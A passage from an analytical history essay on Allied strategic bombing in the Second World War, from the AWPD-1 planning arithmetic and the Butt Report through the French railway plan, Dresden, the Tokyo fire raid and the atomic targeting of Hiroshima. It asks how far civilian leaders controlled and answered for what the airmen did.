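| Aircraft, aluminium and magnesium plants | 30 | 19 | 1,330 |
| Total | 154 | 98 | 6,860 |

The planners expected the loss of 50 power stations to remove about 40 percent of Germany's generating capacity. They wrote that this loss, together with the damage to oil and transport, would "in all probability" cause the collapse of the German military and civil establishment. They listed the aircraft industry as an intermediate objective because German fighters might otherwise stop the bombers. They set aside no force for attacking morale, since weak or badly timed raids on cities might stiffen resistance. But they kept open the option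 of an all-out attack on the population of Berlin once morale began to crack.

They calculated the number of bombers as follows.

1. In practice bombing, assumed here to be from 20,000 feet, half of American bombs fell within 220 feet of the aiming point along the line of flight, and half within 275 feet to either side. One bomb therefore had about a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square.
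2. To be 90 percent sure of one hit, the planners allowed 220 bombs. The usual formula gives 191, so this was slightly cautious. They also counted only one bomb per aircraft, although each would carry several.
3. A group sent 36 bombers on a mission, so 220 bombers meant about six group missions.
4. They assumed that aiming errors in combat would be 2.25 times as large. Because the errors grow in two directions, the number of bombs grows by 2.25 squared, or about five. Each target therefore needed 30 group missions, or 1,080 bomber flights.
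5. Weather over Germany allowed steady bombing for only six months a year. At eight missions a month, a group could fly 48 in that time. The 154 targets needed 4,620 group missions, which came to 98 groups after rounding up for each target system. At 70 aircraft a group, that made 6,860 bombers.

The AWPD-1 planners promised to destroy all 154 targets in a six-month offensive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*, their timetable was that the full offensive could not begin until April 1944 and the targets would be destroyed by September. The article praises the planners, with some reason, since their whole programme called for more than 63,000 aircraft, including trainers, when the air forces had ordered only some 300 heavy bombers for 1941.

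They also admitted to having "only a smattering of facts", and the factor of 2.25 came from 15 British attacks on a single target. If combat errors had been four times as large as on the range, the same calculation would have called for about 22,000 bombers. Britain and the Middle East had airfields for only 3,842 of the 6,860 bombers. The rest would have to wait for a bomber with a 4,000-mile radius, which nobody had built, and until then the available aircraft would fly twice as often.

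The planners called it "vital" to know whether bombers could fly deep into Germany by day without prohibitive losses. They concluded that such raids were feasible, despite thin evidence. German fighters had been able to overtake the new American B-17 each time they intercepted it, but one squadron of British Stirling bombers had reportedly shot down 22 fighters for the loss of two aircraft. An annex on escort fighters conceded that nobody had yet shown that better guns and armour would protect a bomber, and recommended building 13 escorts for tests.

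AWPD-1, the American air plan of 1941, offered no calculation for its most important step, from the loss of 154 targets to the collapse of Germany. The 1942 successor plan, excerpted in *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, changed the target list, adding submarine yards and rubber plants, and cut the bomber force to 2,965. Its planners still had "no doubt" that destroying the targets would be decisive.

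### The Butt Report

The RAF had been bombing Germany since 1940. It soon gave up daylight raids because of the losses, and at night it relied on the crews' own reports of what they had hit. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant who worked for him, check the crews' claims against 633 photographs taken by cameras that the bomb release had triggered.

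In August 1941, the month of AWPD-1, Butt reported that only one in three crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. A circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles, so even crews who came that close might have hit nothing useful.

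Sir Richard Peirse, who commanded the bombers, rejected the findings because they did not fit the damage he believed his crews had done, according to an account at Weapons and Warfare. Another commander, Air Vice-Marshal Carr, said that an aircraft without a photograph of the exact target had not necessarily missed it. That may be true of a single aircraft, but a rate of one in ten would still be poor unless there were a great many such exceptions.

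The Air Staff then commissioned its own study, which used the damage that German bombs had done to British cities to conclude that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. The calculation was based on bombs that had landed on towns, so it did little to address Butt's finding that most British bombs landed elsewhere.

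### Cherwell's arithmetic

In February 1942 the RAF received a directive to bomb whole urban areas, which are much easier to hit than factories. The next month Cherwell gave Churchill a memorandum in support of the offensive. He used studies of the raids on Hull, Birmingham and other British towns, where a ton of bombs had made between 100 and 200 people homeless. He expected each bomber to drop about 40 tons in its lifetime, and British factories to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of the resulting 400,000 tons fell on built-up areas, the bombs would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Germany's 58 largest towns had 22 million inhabitants. Cherwell thought there was little doubt that homelessness on this scale would break the spirit of the people.

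Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the government on air warfare, questioned the inputs to Cherwell's estimate. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. Those two changes reduce the useful tonnage from 200,000 to 70,000 and the number of homeless to between 7 and 14 million. He also said the new navigation aids would not be ready before 1943. According to the archive's summary of *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* (Tizard, 1942), the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who directed operational research for the navy, thought Cherwell's estimate was six times too high.

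Cherwell (1942) replied in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42* that an intensive campaign would be catastrophic for Germany even on Tizard's figures. This was a reasonable answer about destruction, but it did not address whether bombing was the best use of the aircraft. Tizard thought attacking German submarines would bring a better military return for the same effort (The Spectator, 1965), and Blackett agreed.

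Cherwell had some professional support. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared Cherwell's estimate of the tonnage needed with one by Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander, and found little difference. That agreement is reassuring only if the estimates rested on different assumptions, and the doubtful assumption here was bombing accuracy. Three weeks after Cherwell's memorandum, the RAF sent 69 aircraft to bomb Cologne using only Gee, a new radio navigation aid. Some of the bombs fell as far as ten miles away, according to the Government of Canada's official air force history. The same history describes a Berlin raid in which only five of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of the aiming point, although the crews had radar. The raid still did considerable damage.

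Later accounts oversimplified the dispute by blaming the bombing policy on Cherwell's arithmetic. The directive to bomb urban areas came before his memorandum, so the arithmetic cannot have caused the policy, though it helped the policy survive. Wilkie (1994), in *Massacre by miscalculation*, blames hundreds of thousands of deaths on Cherwell's error, and follows the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow in saying that a post-war survey proved his estimate ten times too high. When the scientist Solly Zuckerman looked into the tenfold figure, he traced it to a lecture by Blackett and found nothing about it in the American survey's report on housing (Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*).

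Cherwell overestimated how many Germans bombing would make homeless. The total was about 7.5 million by the end of the war, even though the RAF dropped 676,000 tons of bombs in 1944 alone. His claim about morale had even less support. Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal finished their study of Hull and Birmingham nine days after Cherwell's memorandum, which drew on their work. They found anxiety in the two towns but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health.

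The War Cabinet had to choose between experts, and asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to look into their views. He doubted that Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held out on land. Feaver's model suggests that a government that distrusts its airmen can consult a second expert, but here the experts disagreed, and the one closest to the prime minister supported the airmen.

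### Schweinfurt and the missing escorts

The American Eighth Air Force tried the Tactical School's method by bombing Schweinfurt, a town whose factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Nearly every machine needs bearings, so the town was close to an ideal target for testing a theory about key industries.

The fullest account of the results comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which the Secretary of War set up in November 1944. Its directors were mostly civilians. Its teams followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, collected production records, and questioned thousands of Germans, including most of the surviving leaders. They could not reach targets in Soviet hands. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987) reprints the summary report of September 1945.

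American bomber losses in the 1943 raids on Schweinfurt were far higher than the planners of 1941 had allowed for. The planners had assumed the loss of a fifth of the aircraft in combat units each month, which works out at about 4 percent of the bombers on each mission. On 17 August, 36 of the 200 bombers that attacked Schweinfurt did not return, a loss of 18 percent. On 14 October, German fighters met 228 bombers beyond the range of their escorts, and the Americans lost 62, or 27 percent, with another 138 damaged. The Eighth Air Force then stopped its deep raids without escort and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

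The first raid cut the town's output to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. The Germans then used up stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings of the scarce types, and dispersed the industry. Machine tools survived much better than the buildings around them. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. The Americans did not follow up the damage because they could not sustain the losses, though the planners had counted on being able to. This weakens the argument that the theory never had a fair test.

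Bombing was also less accurate than planners had assumed. The scatter they assumed in 1941 for combat would have put just over half of the bombs aimed at precision targets within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The Survey found that only about 20 percent landed that close over the whole campaign, though the proportion reached 70 percent in February 1945.

The Americans attacked every known aircraft plant in Germany from late February 1944, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, against 15,596 in 1942. The German air force collapsed despite this increase. American P-51 and P-47 fighters could now escort the bombers into Germany, and commanders told the fighter pilots to seek out German fighters instead of only guarding the formation. On D-Day, in June 1944, the German air force had 80 operational aircraft in France to oppose the invasion. The bombing contributed to the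 collapse by drawing German fighters into battle, but much of the collapse was due to the long-range escort, which AWPD-1 had treated as a possible need.

### What oil and transport showed

The planners were also wrong about how much slack Germany had. They thought its economy was under heavy strain and its railways were working at capacity. The Survey found that the economy had not fully mobilised, many factories ran only one shift, and the railways had more lines and yards than they needed. Arms production tripled under Albert Speer, the minister in charge from early 1942. RAF raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect war production, because most factories stood on the outskirts and output usually recovered within weeks. German morale fell and people lost faith in victory, but in a police state most kept working.

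Two of the target systems from 1941 nevertheless proved very good choices. Concentrated attacks on synthetic oil plants began in May 1944. Their output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel production dropped from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Pilots received less training because fuel was short, and early in 1945 the Russians overran 1,200 German tanks that had run out of petrol. The same plants supplied nitrogen for explosives, and by the end of 1944 the Germans were filling shells partly with rock salt.

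The Survey judged that the attack on railways and canals was the decisive blow against the German economy. The railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944 but only 214,000 in one week of early March 1945, and factories that had survived the bombing ran out of coal.

Even the successes took far more effort than the planners had expected. They had allowed 1,080 bomber flights to destroy a target, followed by an occasional small raid to prevent repairs. Bombers attacked Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, 22 times over a year, making 6,552 flights, because several thousand workers kept repairing it. It still produced 9 percent of its capacity on average.

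The Survey concluded that Allied air power was "decisive in the war in Western Europe", but this covers the defeat of the submarines and the support of the armies as well as the bombing of industry. Bombing achieved a good deal less than the theory of the 1930s had promised. The dominant Allied plan had always included an invasion, and although the German economy was close to collapse by the end, the full effects had not reached the front lines when Allied troops overran them.

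### Field Manual 100-20

American airmen gained more authority before these results were known. In July 1943, a month before the first Schweinfurt raid, the War Department issued Field Manual 100-20, *Command and Employment of Air Power*. Under the manual, land power and air power were equals. A theatre commander was to command his air units through an air force commander, and could attach them to ground units only if those ground units were fighting independently or were cut off.

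The reason given for central control was flexibility. Aircraft can concentrate anywhere in a theatre within hours if one person controls them, but not if each ground commander keeps a few for his own front. Allied commanders had learned this in Tunisia the previous winter, when they scattered their aircraft this way and the Germans did not.

This was a sound argument from experience. It gave airmen operational autonomy much like Huntington would later recommend, since the theatre commander still set the goals. But the experience came from desert battles, and an officer can know how to concentrate fighters over Tunisia without knowing how losing ball bearings would affect the German economy. The manual also put strategic bombing under airmen's command, although their expertise in it still rested mostly on theory.

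### Expertise and interest

Armed services also have reasons to prefer some theories to others. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen compares French, British and German doctrine between the wars. He argues that services tend to favour offensive doctrines because attacking lets them fight according to their own plan and justifies larger budgets and more independence. Strategic bombing offered air forces all of these advantages.

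In his British example, civilians corrected the experts. RAF leaders in the 1930s wanted to spend most of their money on bombers. Ministers, alarmed by Germany, insisted on more fighters, and in 1940 those fighters won the Battle of Britain. This counts against Huntington's second premise, that civilian interference makes forces less effective. The example is not clear-cut, because ministers also liked fighters for being cheaper, and airmen such as Hugh Dowding built the defence system that used them.

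The historian Tami Davis Biddle puts more weight on sincere error. In *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002), she shows how British and American airmen took the ambiguous record of the First World War as support for what they already believed, and were slow to notice the gap between their claims and what their crews could do. Peirse's response to the Butt Report is an example. The two explanations are compatible but call for different precautions. If Posen is right, a minister should ask what a service stands to gain from its advice. But that question will not expose sincere errors, so to find those the minister needs someone outside the service to measure results, as Butt did.

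Huntington's first premise should therefore be narrower. Airmen in 1941 knew much more than any minister about flying and aiming a bomber. But they had no special knowledge of how an economy responds to losing its ball bearings, or a population to losing its homes, and they had never tried to cause either loss. They presented all of this as a single body of military expertise, so a politician would have found it hard to tell which claims rested on knowledge.

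Defenders of the airmen reply that all new expertise starts this way, and that the doctrine improved with experience. By 1944 the airmen had escorts, bombed more accurately and chose better targets, and they attacked oil plants again as soon as the Germans repaired them. The CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes a wartime unit that developed something close to a general theory of bombing in its first six months, then spent two years refining it using the results. This is a good reply, though some of the improvement came simply from dropping more bombs. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons on Germany in the second half of 1944, against 150,700 in all of 1943, and the Survey notes that for this reason alone, a target attacked with poor results in 1943 might have yielded major returns a year later.

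Experience also corrects only the mistakes people see. Electric power had been the largest target system in AWPD-1, but the Allies never attacked it systematically, partly because they came to believe that the Germans could switch power between regions. After the war the Survey found that this was wrong. German officials had feared that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was. Losing 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity, close to the 1941 planners' estimate of about 40 percent for 50 stations.

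## Who answered for the bombing of 1944 and 1945?

The Bombing Survey came too late to help choose targets. During the war, Allied leaders had to judge bombing plans from the airmen's estimates, and some examined them much more closely than others. In the spring of 1944, Winston Churchill spent weeks arguing about the danger to French civilians living near railway yards. Less than a year later, American bombers burned down nearly sixteen square miles of Tokyo in one night, in a campaign that no top government leader had planned.

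### The French railways

The armies landing in Normandy would be in danger for weeks if German reinforcements could arrive by train faster than Allied ones arrived by sea. *How Many Frenchmen Did You Kill?* (Dodd and Knapp, 2008) traces the Allied plan for preventing this to Solly Zuckerman, who had earlier studied the bombing of Hull and Birmingham. By late January 1944 he had prepared proposals to attack about 79 railway centres in France and Belgium, above all their repair shops. General Dwight Eisenhower commanded the invasion, and his British deputy, Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, became the plan's chief advocate.

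Other airmen opposed the plan. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of the RAF's Bomber Command, said his crews could not hit railway yards accurately enough, and he wanted to go on bombing Germany. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers, wanted to attack German oil plants. Trial raids in March proved Harris wrong about accuracy, and Spaatz conceded that oil raids would have little immediate effect. The decisive meeting was on 25 March. According to *SHAEF's Air Problems, January-June 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Eisenhower held there that the plan needed only to reduce German transport, "however small" the reduction, if there was no alternative.

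That was a sensible standard for choosing between uses of a bomber, but it did not account for the people living near the yards. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, raised the subject at the end of the meeting and asked that the War Cabinet consider it. British officials had estimated 80,000 to 160,000 casualties, of whom 20,000 to 40,000 might die.

Ministers could argue about these deaths in advance because of their own rule. Since 1940 the War Cabinet had forbidden attacks in occupied countries when crews might miss and a large error could do serious damage to a populated area. The airmen therefore had to ask permission to attack many of the railway targets. No such rule protected Germans, and in its policy statement of October 1942 the government argued that the enemy's "unrestricted air warfare" justified the area bombing of Germany, Italy and Japan.

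The War Cabinet had set the French rule aside once before. In January 1943, when German submarines seemed to be winning the Battle of the Atlantic, the head of the navy asked for area bombing of the French ports the submarines used. The cabinet agreed, and the Air Ministry told Harris that he could choose any aiming point, even if the bombing devastated the inhabited parts of a town. The raids wrecked Lorient but left the concrete submarine pens intact, and Harris himself called the policy futile. Responsibility was at least clear, because ministers had approved the bombing knowing what it would do to the town.

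In 1944 ministers were much more reluctant to approve bombing that would kill French civilians. Churchill doubted the military value of "slaughtering" them and feared an "unhealable breach" between France and its Atlantic allies. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, thought the French might accept deaths in the heat of battle but not as part of a calculated plan, and he worried that Europe was already looking to Russia. Eisenhower's staff had no special knowledge of these political questions. Yet ministers could act on their judgements only by interfering with the target list, which Huntington would have left to the commander.

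Churchill proposed a ceiling of 10,000 French deaths, and the cabinet asked for a plan that would kill no more than 100 people at any one target. Eisenhower replied that the bombers had no other way to help the army get ashore. He said that bombing troop concentrations and supply dumps instead would probably kill four Frenchmen for every German. But he suspended attacks on 27 targets in heavily populated districts at the end of April, according to *Preliminary Operations*, another official history chapter. The plan kept growing as ministers tried to control it. Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the invasion's air commander, admitted in a despatch printed in The Gazette that the area under attack finally had "little limitation".

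On 7 May Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, writing that he was by no means convinced the plan was wise, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American air forces' official history. Roosevelt replied that he regretted the loss of civilian lives but would not, from so far away, restrict the responsible commanders in any way they thought might endanger the invasion or cost more Allied soldiers their lives.

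Roosevelt's answer is close to Huntington's theory in its pure form. Tedder certainly knew more than Roosevelt about railways, but Churchill had asked how many French lives the plan was worth, and generals have no special expertise in that. Roosevelt would face American voters that November, but the French civilians under the bombs had no vote in that election.

Eisenhower also had unusual bargaining power. Earlier in the year, Churchill wanted to keep the British heavy bombers independent of Eisenhower, who said he would "simply have to go home" if the British gave the invasion less than an all-out effort. Churchill gave way. In Feaver's model the principal threatens to dismiss the agent, but here the agent threatened to leave, and no politician could risk losing him a few months before D-Day.

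Tedder kept a running count for Churchill, who sent him one-line notes such as "How does your score stand now?" On 23 May Tedder put the deaths at 6,062 and reported a "credit balance" of 3,938. A week later the Axis figures he was using had reached 10,776. Dodd and Knapp think the total probably did not exceed 10,000 by much, because the historian Eddy Florentin's accounts of separate raids add up to just under 11,000. Some raids killed far more people than the cabinet had hoped. On 18 April, before Eisenhower's suspension, Bomber Command killed 1,500 people in three raids. The first estimates of deaths were too high, mainly because planners had exaggerated the weight of bombs they would need, so it is hard to say how many lives the ceiling saved.

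The bombing worked better than Allied intelligence realised. French rail traffic fell by 60 percent between 1 March and 6 June, but a week before D-Day Eisenhower's intelligence staff reported that the bombing had achieved nothing important. The planners had also overestimated how hard it would be to destroy bridges. They had left bridges out of the plan because experience in Italy suggested that each would take far too many bombs, but in May airmen brought down bridges along the Seine with about 220 tons each. By D-Day the Allies had dropped 71,000 tons of bombs on rail centres and 4,400 tons on bridges.

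Airmen and historians have disagreed ever since about which attacks did more. Bridges could not have replaced every other target, because bombing those on the Loire before D-Day would have helped the Germans guess where the Allies would land. But Churchill kept asking for a less deadly alternative, and he did not get one partly because the experts made a mistaken estimate.

The Allies did not consult the French before the bombing began, and by 26 April the air forces had already hit 32 of the 79 targets. In early May General Charles de Gaulle's French Committee of National Liberation asked for a say in the choice of targets and proposed that it take control of the bombing. The Allies did not take that proposal seriously, but Eisenhower's chief of staff arranged for General Joseph Koenig, who led the French forces in Britain, to consult with Tedder. Koenig said that the French would accept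 twice the expected loss to be rid of the Germans. His statement is some evidence that the French would have consented, but he was an unelected general in London.

Political control largely lapsed after the landings. Bombing in support of British attacks killed some 2,000 people in Caen in July, and raids on Le Havre killed more than 1,500 in September. Dodd and Knapp say that raids on this scale would once have needed cabinet approval, but Eisenhower's headquarters now decided on them. Churchill had told Roosevelt before D-Day that once Allied soldiers were dying in larger numbers, "a new proportion establishes itself in men's minds". On 10 July he asked Tedder, "How many Frenchmen did you kill?" Tedder answered that the dead in Caen and elsewhere might far exceed the 10,000 of the railway plan, and Churchill did not pursue the matter.

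### Harris and the oil plants

Eisenhower gave up control of the heavy bombers in September 1944. Portal resumed control of the British ones and made oil their first target, because German fuel production had collapsed under the summer's attacks. Harris disagreed. In the spring he had dismissed Spaatz's oil plan as another of the panaceas people kept pressing on the air forces, and he still thought destroying cities would do more to end the war.

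Harris and Portal argued about the oil policy by letter all winter. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland quote the letters in the British official history of the bombing (1961). Harris sent more aircraft against oil than before but still gave cities a larger share. In January 1945 he told Portal that he had no faith in the policy and asked him to consider whether to keep him in command. Portal kept him, accepted his assurance that he would do his best, and wrote that they would have to wait until after the war to find out who was right.

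Portal could see each morning where Harris's bombers had gone, so he hardly faced the monitoring problem Feaver describes. Punishing Harris was harder, because Harris was famous, had access to Churchill and was helping to win the war. Harris could also do much of what he wanted without breaking an order. Weather might rule out a distant oil plant on any given night. Dodd and Knapp also quote a contemporary remark that bombing directives gave "unlimited scope for our differences of interpretation".

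Harris had stated his objections openly and offered to step down, which is roughly what Huntington asks of an officer. But his nightly choices between an oil plant and a city added up over a winter to a choice between two ways of ending the war, and he and Portal made that choice largely between themselves. Portal was a superior officer rather than a politician, so even strict obedience to him would not have made ministers consider it.

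### Dresden and Churchill's minute

Churchill helped start the process that led to the bombing of Dresden. In late January 1945, as the Red Army advanced into eastern Germany, he asked Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, whether Berlin and other large cities in the east were not now especially attractive targets. He wanted an answer by the next day. Sir Norman Bottomley, Portal's deputy, then asked Harris to attack Berlin, Dresden, Leipzig and Chemnitz. Harris's bombers burned the centre of Dresden on the night of 13 February, and American bombers attacked the city the next day. A commission of historians later concluded that up to 25,000 people had died.

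Churchill did not choose the date, the aiming point or the mixture of bombs. If he had asked for a bridge and the RAF had burned a city, it would be fair to hold the airmen responsible for the method. But he asked about cities, and the RAF had been attacking German cities in this way for three years with the cabinet's approval.

The Dresden raid caused Churchill political trouble when an Allied correspondent wrote of "deliberate terror bombing" and the report reached the House of Commons. On 28 March he sent the chiefs of staff a minute asking them to reconsider raids on German cities whose real purpose, he wrote, was "increasing the terror, though under other pretexts" (*Minute, Winston Churchill to General Ismay, 28/3/45*, 1945). He asked for more precise attacks on military objectives rather than "mere acts of terror and wanton destruction, however impressive". The International Churchill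 Society (2015), following Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert, connects the minute with accounts of Dresden that Churchill had been shown.

Bottomley asked Harris for his opinion the same day, in *Minute, Norman Bottomley to Arthur Harris, 28/3/45* (1945). Harris replied that the charge insulted both the Air Ministry's policy and the way Bomber Command had carried it out. He deliberately mentioned both, because he had not invented area bombing by himself and did not intend to take sole responsibility for it. Later that day, Portal reported in *Minute, Charles Portal to Norman Bottomley, 28/3/45* (1945) that Churchill had agreed to withdraw the minute and would redraft it to ask only whether area bombing still served the Allies' interests.

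The new version, *Minute, Winston Churchill to General Ismay, 1/4/45* (1945), does not mention terror. Churchill argued that a ruined Germany would cause great difficulties for the occupying forces, and that the attacks should not "do more harm to ourselves in the long run" than to the enemy's war effort. In *Minute, Norman Bottomley to Arthur Harris, 1/1/45* (1945), which the archive has evidently misdated by three months, Bottomley told Harris that the accusation no longer stood.

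In the first minute Churchill wrote about area bombing as if other people had been doing it without his knowledge. Portal was right to object, even though Churchill's description of the raids was not obviously false. The second minute better illustrates political control, because Churchill gave a reason that was his responsibility to weigh and asked for a change of policy. But he did so in private, five weeks before the war in Europe ended, and the public did not hear about the accusation or its withdrawal.

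Churchill paid closer attention to operational detail when Londoners might suffer the consequences. On 14 April, Churchill (1945) reluctantly agreed that President Harry Truman could use pilotless bombers against German cities. He stressed that they would achieve little so late in the war and, because the Germans might retaliate, reminded Truman of the losses London had already suffered.

### The fire raid on Tokyo

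In the Pacific, the American air forces first tried to bomb factories in daylight from very high altitude. Haywood Hansell, who had helped write AWPD-1, commanded the new B-29 bombers there until January 1945, when Arnold replaced him with General Curtis LeMay. Ralph (2023), in *Improvised Destruction*, argues that the failure of precision bombing endangered the B-29 programme and, with it, the airmen's hope of independence from the army. Arnold put intense pressure on LeMay to make the bombers work. Posen warns about this kind of motive, which here affected the conduct of a campaign as well as the doctrine behind it.

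LeMay sent his bombers to Tokyo on the night of 9 March at about 5,000 to 9,000 feet, loaded with incendiaries and without most of their guns. The fires killed at least 83,793 people, injured more than 40,918 and left over a million homeless, according to *It Made a Lot of Sense to Kill Skilled Workers* (Searle, 2023). Earlier raids had mostly used high explosive against factories and killed few civilians, but from then on the air forces put most of their effort into burning cities.

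The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, credits LeMay with the new tactics and states that their success marked him as one of the greatest air commanders of the war. He was responsible for the changes to the bombers' altitude, the hour of attack and the guns they carried. But Arnold's planners had been studying how to burn Japanese cities since 1943 and had asked for trial fire raids. Ralph concludes that officers improvised the campaign in small steps, for changing reasons, without anyone at the highest levels of government planning it. If he is right, it is hard to identify a single moment when a civilian could have approved or rejected the campaign.

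LeMay had thought about who would answer for the raid, but only within the air force. He wrote in his memoirs that he did not tell Arnold about the plan in advance, so that if it failed Arnold could dismiss him and let someone else try. He was accepting professional responsibility for losing bombers, but nobody had to accept responsibility in advance for what the raid would do to the people of Tokyo.

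Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was the civilian head of the army and its air forces. Contrapunk's *Day 34 book excerpt American Arsenal* (2015), a blog's copy of a passage from a history of American weapons, reports that after the Tokyo raid Stimson asked Arnold whether the air forces had departed from precision bombing. Arnold told him that the strategy had not changed and that civilian casualties were only incidental, and Stimson accepted the answer. On 16 May Stimson told Truman, who had become president in April, that he was holding the air forces to precision bombing as far as possible.

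Stimson's diary records another such conversation on 1 June, after more fire raids on Tokyo. Stimson reminded Arnold that Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary for air, had promised him only precision bombing. Arnold explained that Japanese industry was scattered among people's homes and that the air forces were trying to limit the damage. Five days later Stimson told Truman that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. He also said he feared that the air forces would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the atomic bomb would have no fair background against which to show its strength.

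The passage Contrapunk copied concludes that Stimson must have known what was happening. He was certainly in a position to know, since he had complained to Arnold about what he read in the newspapers. Arnold misled him, but Stimson kept asking Arnold, the man with the strongest interest in the answer. Cherwell had sent Butt to look at the photographs in 1941, and Stimson could have done something similar.

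Stimson also had no rule requiring LeMay to get permission before burning a Japanese city, so he learned of each raid afterwards and would have had to stop a campaign that his own generals regarded as a success. He, Roosevelt and then Truman all had the authority to stop it. The fire raids lasted five months, long enough to count their silence as approval. But silent approval is a weaker kind of responsibility than the British cabinet accepted when it argued over bombing French railway yards one at a time.

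### Kyoto

Stimson did overrule the military on one target, Kyoto. A committee under General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, had met since late April to choose where to drop the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee's scientists and air force officers settled on Kokura, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto in late May. Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015) says the committee kept potential targets on a "reserved" list, which protected them from LeMay's fire raids. Groves particularly wanted Kyoto because it was large and undamaged enough to give "complete knowledge" of the bomb's effects, a phrase quoted in MiGFlug's *The City at the Top of the List*.

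Groves wanted Kyoto as a target for a technical reason, which Stimson did not dispute. Stimson refused because Kyoto was Japan's old capital, full of historic and artistic treasures, and because he thought destroying it might turn the Japanese against the United States after the war. Groves repeatedly pressed him to reconsider, and in July had a last appeal cabled to him at the Potsdam conference. Stimson took it to Truman, who agreed to spare the city. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (2023), calls Stimson's efforts "unprecedented and extraordinary" and rejects the popular story that he was protecting a place he had visited as a newlywed.

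Stimson's intervention shows that a civilian could take a decision about one target back from the generals, and that they would obey. It did not shorten the list of cities, because the planners added Nagasaki.

It may also have misled the president. Truman wrote in his journal at Potsdam that he and Stimson had chosen "a purely military" target, "and not women and children". In an interview with Will Thomas for the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein said this entry made him doubt the usual story of the decision. He argues on his blog, Restricted Data, that Stimson had contrasted civilian Kyoto with military Hiroshima, and that Truman took the contrast too literally. In a later post, he says there is good reason to think Truman did not understand that Hiroshima was a city with a military base in it.

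This reading fits Truman's radio address of 9 August, in which he called Hiroshima a military base. But Truman could also have been comforting himself or writing for posterity, and we cannot tell which from his journal alone. Stimson and the other civilians on his Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, understood the target much better. On 31 May they had agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

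### The order of 25 July

Spaatz, who had moved to the Pacific, refused to drop an atomic bomb without a written order. General Thomas Handy, the army's acting chief of staff, signed one on 25 July. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to use further bombs on the same cities as soon as the bombs were ready. Stimson approved the order, according to Sean Malloy's *Four Days in May*. Truman signed no order of his own, and later bombs did not require a new order.

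Under this order, the number of cities the United States would destroy depended on how fast its factories could make plutonium. The choice of city depended partly on visibility. On 9 August the crew carrying the second bomb found Kokura hidden by haze and smoke and flew on to Nagasaki. Choosing a target by visibility is about as operational as a decision can be, and it determined which city's people would die.

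Groves later described Truman's part as "noninterference", or "a decision not to upset the existing plans". Wellerstein, who quotes Groves at Restricted Data, agrees that Truman's role was extremely peripheral. He counts only two major issues concerning the wartime bomb in which Truman was involved, one of which was Kyoto. Truman still bore some responsibility, because he knew that the bomb existed and that his officers were about to use it, and he could have stopped them with a telephone call.

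Truman stopped the atomic bombings the day after Nagasaki. Groves had just told General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, in a memorandum that another bomb would be ready to drop after about 17 August. Marshall wrote on it that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, noted in his diary that Truman had told the cabinet he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids". If Wellerstein is right about Hiroshima, Truman was reacting to something he had learned only after the bombing.

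Truman's halt applied only to atomic bombs, and the fire raids continued, with a short pause, until 14 August. The distinction made little sense in terms of deaths, because the first raid on Tokyo had killed about as many people as an atomic bomb could. It made more sense politically, because Japan had offered to surrender on one condition the day Truman ordered the halt, and people would judge the new weapon by how the president used it.

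### The accounts they gave afterwards

Truman defended the bombing for the rest of his life. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision*, he claimed after the war that it had prevented at least 250,000 American casualties. In June 1945 Marshall had been reluctant to give him any total, but thought casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu, the first island to be invaded, should not exceed the 31,000 suffered on Luzon. Some historians have used the battle for Okinawa to estimate about 268,000 casualties on Kyushu, so Truman's claim was not absurd, but it was more certain than anything his advisers had told him.

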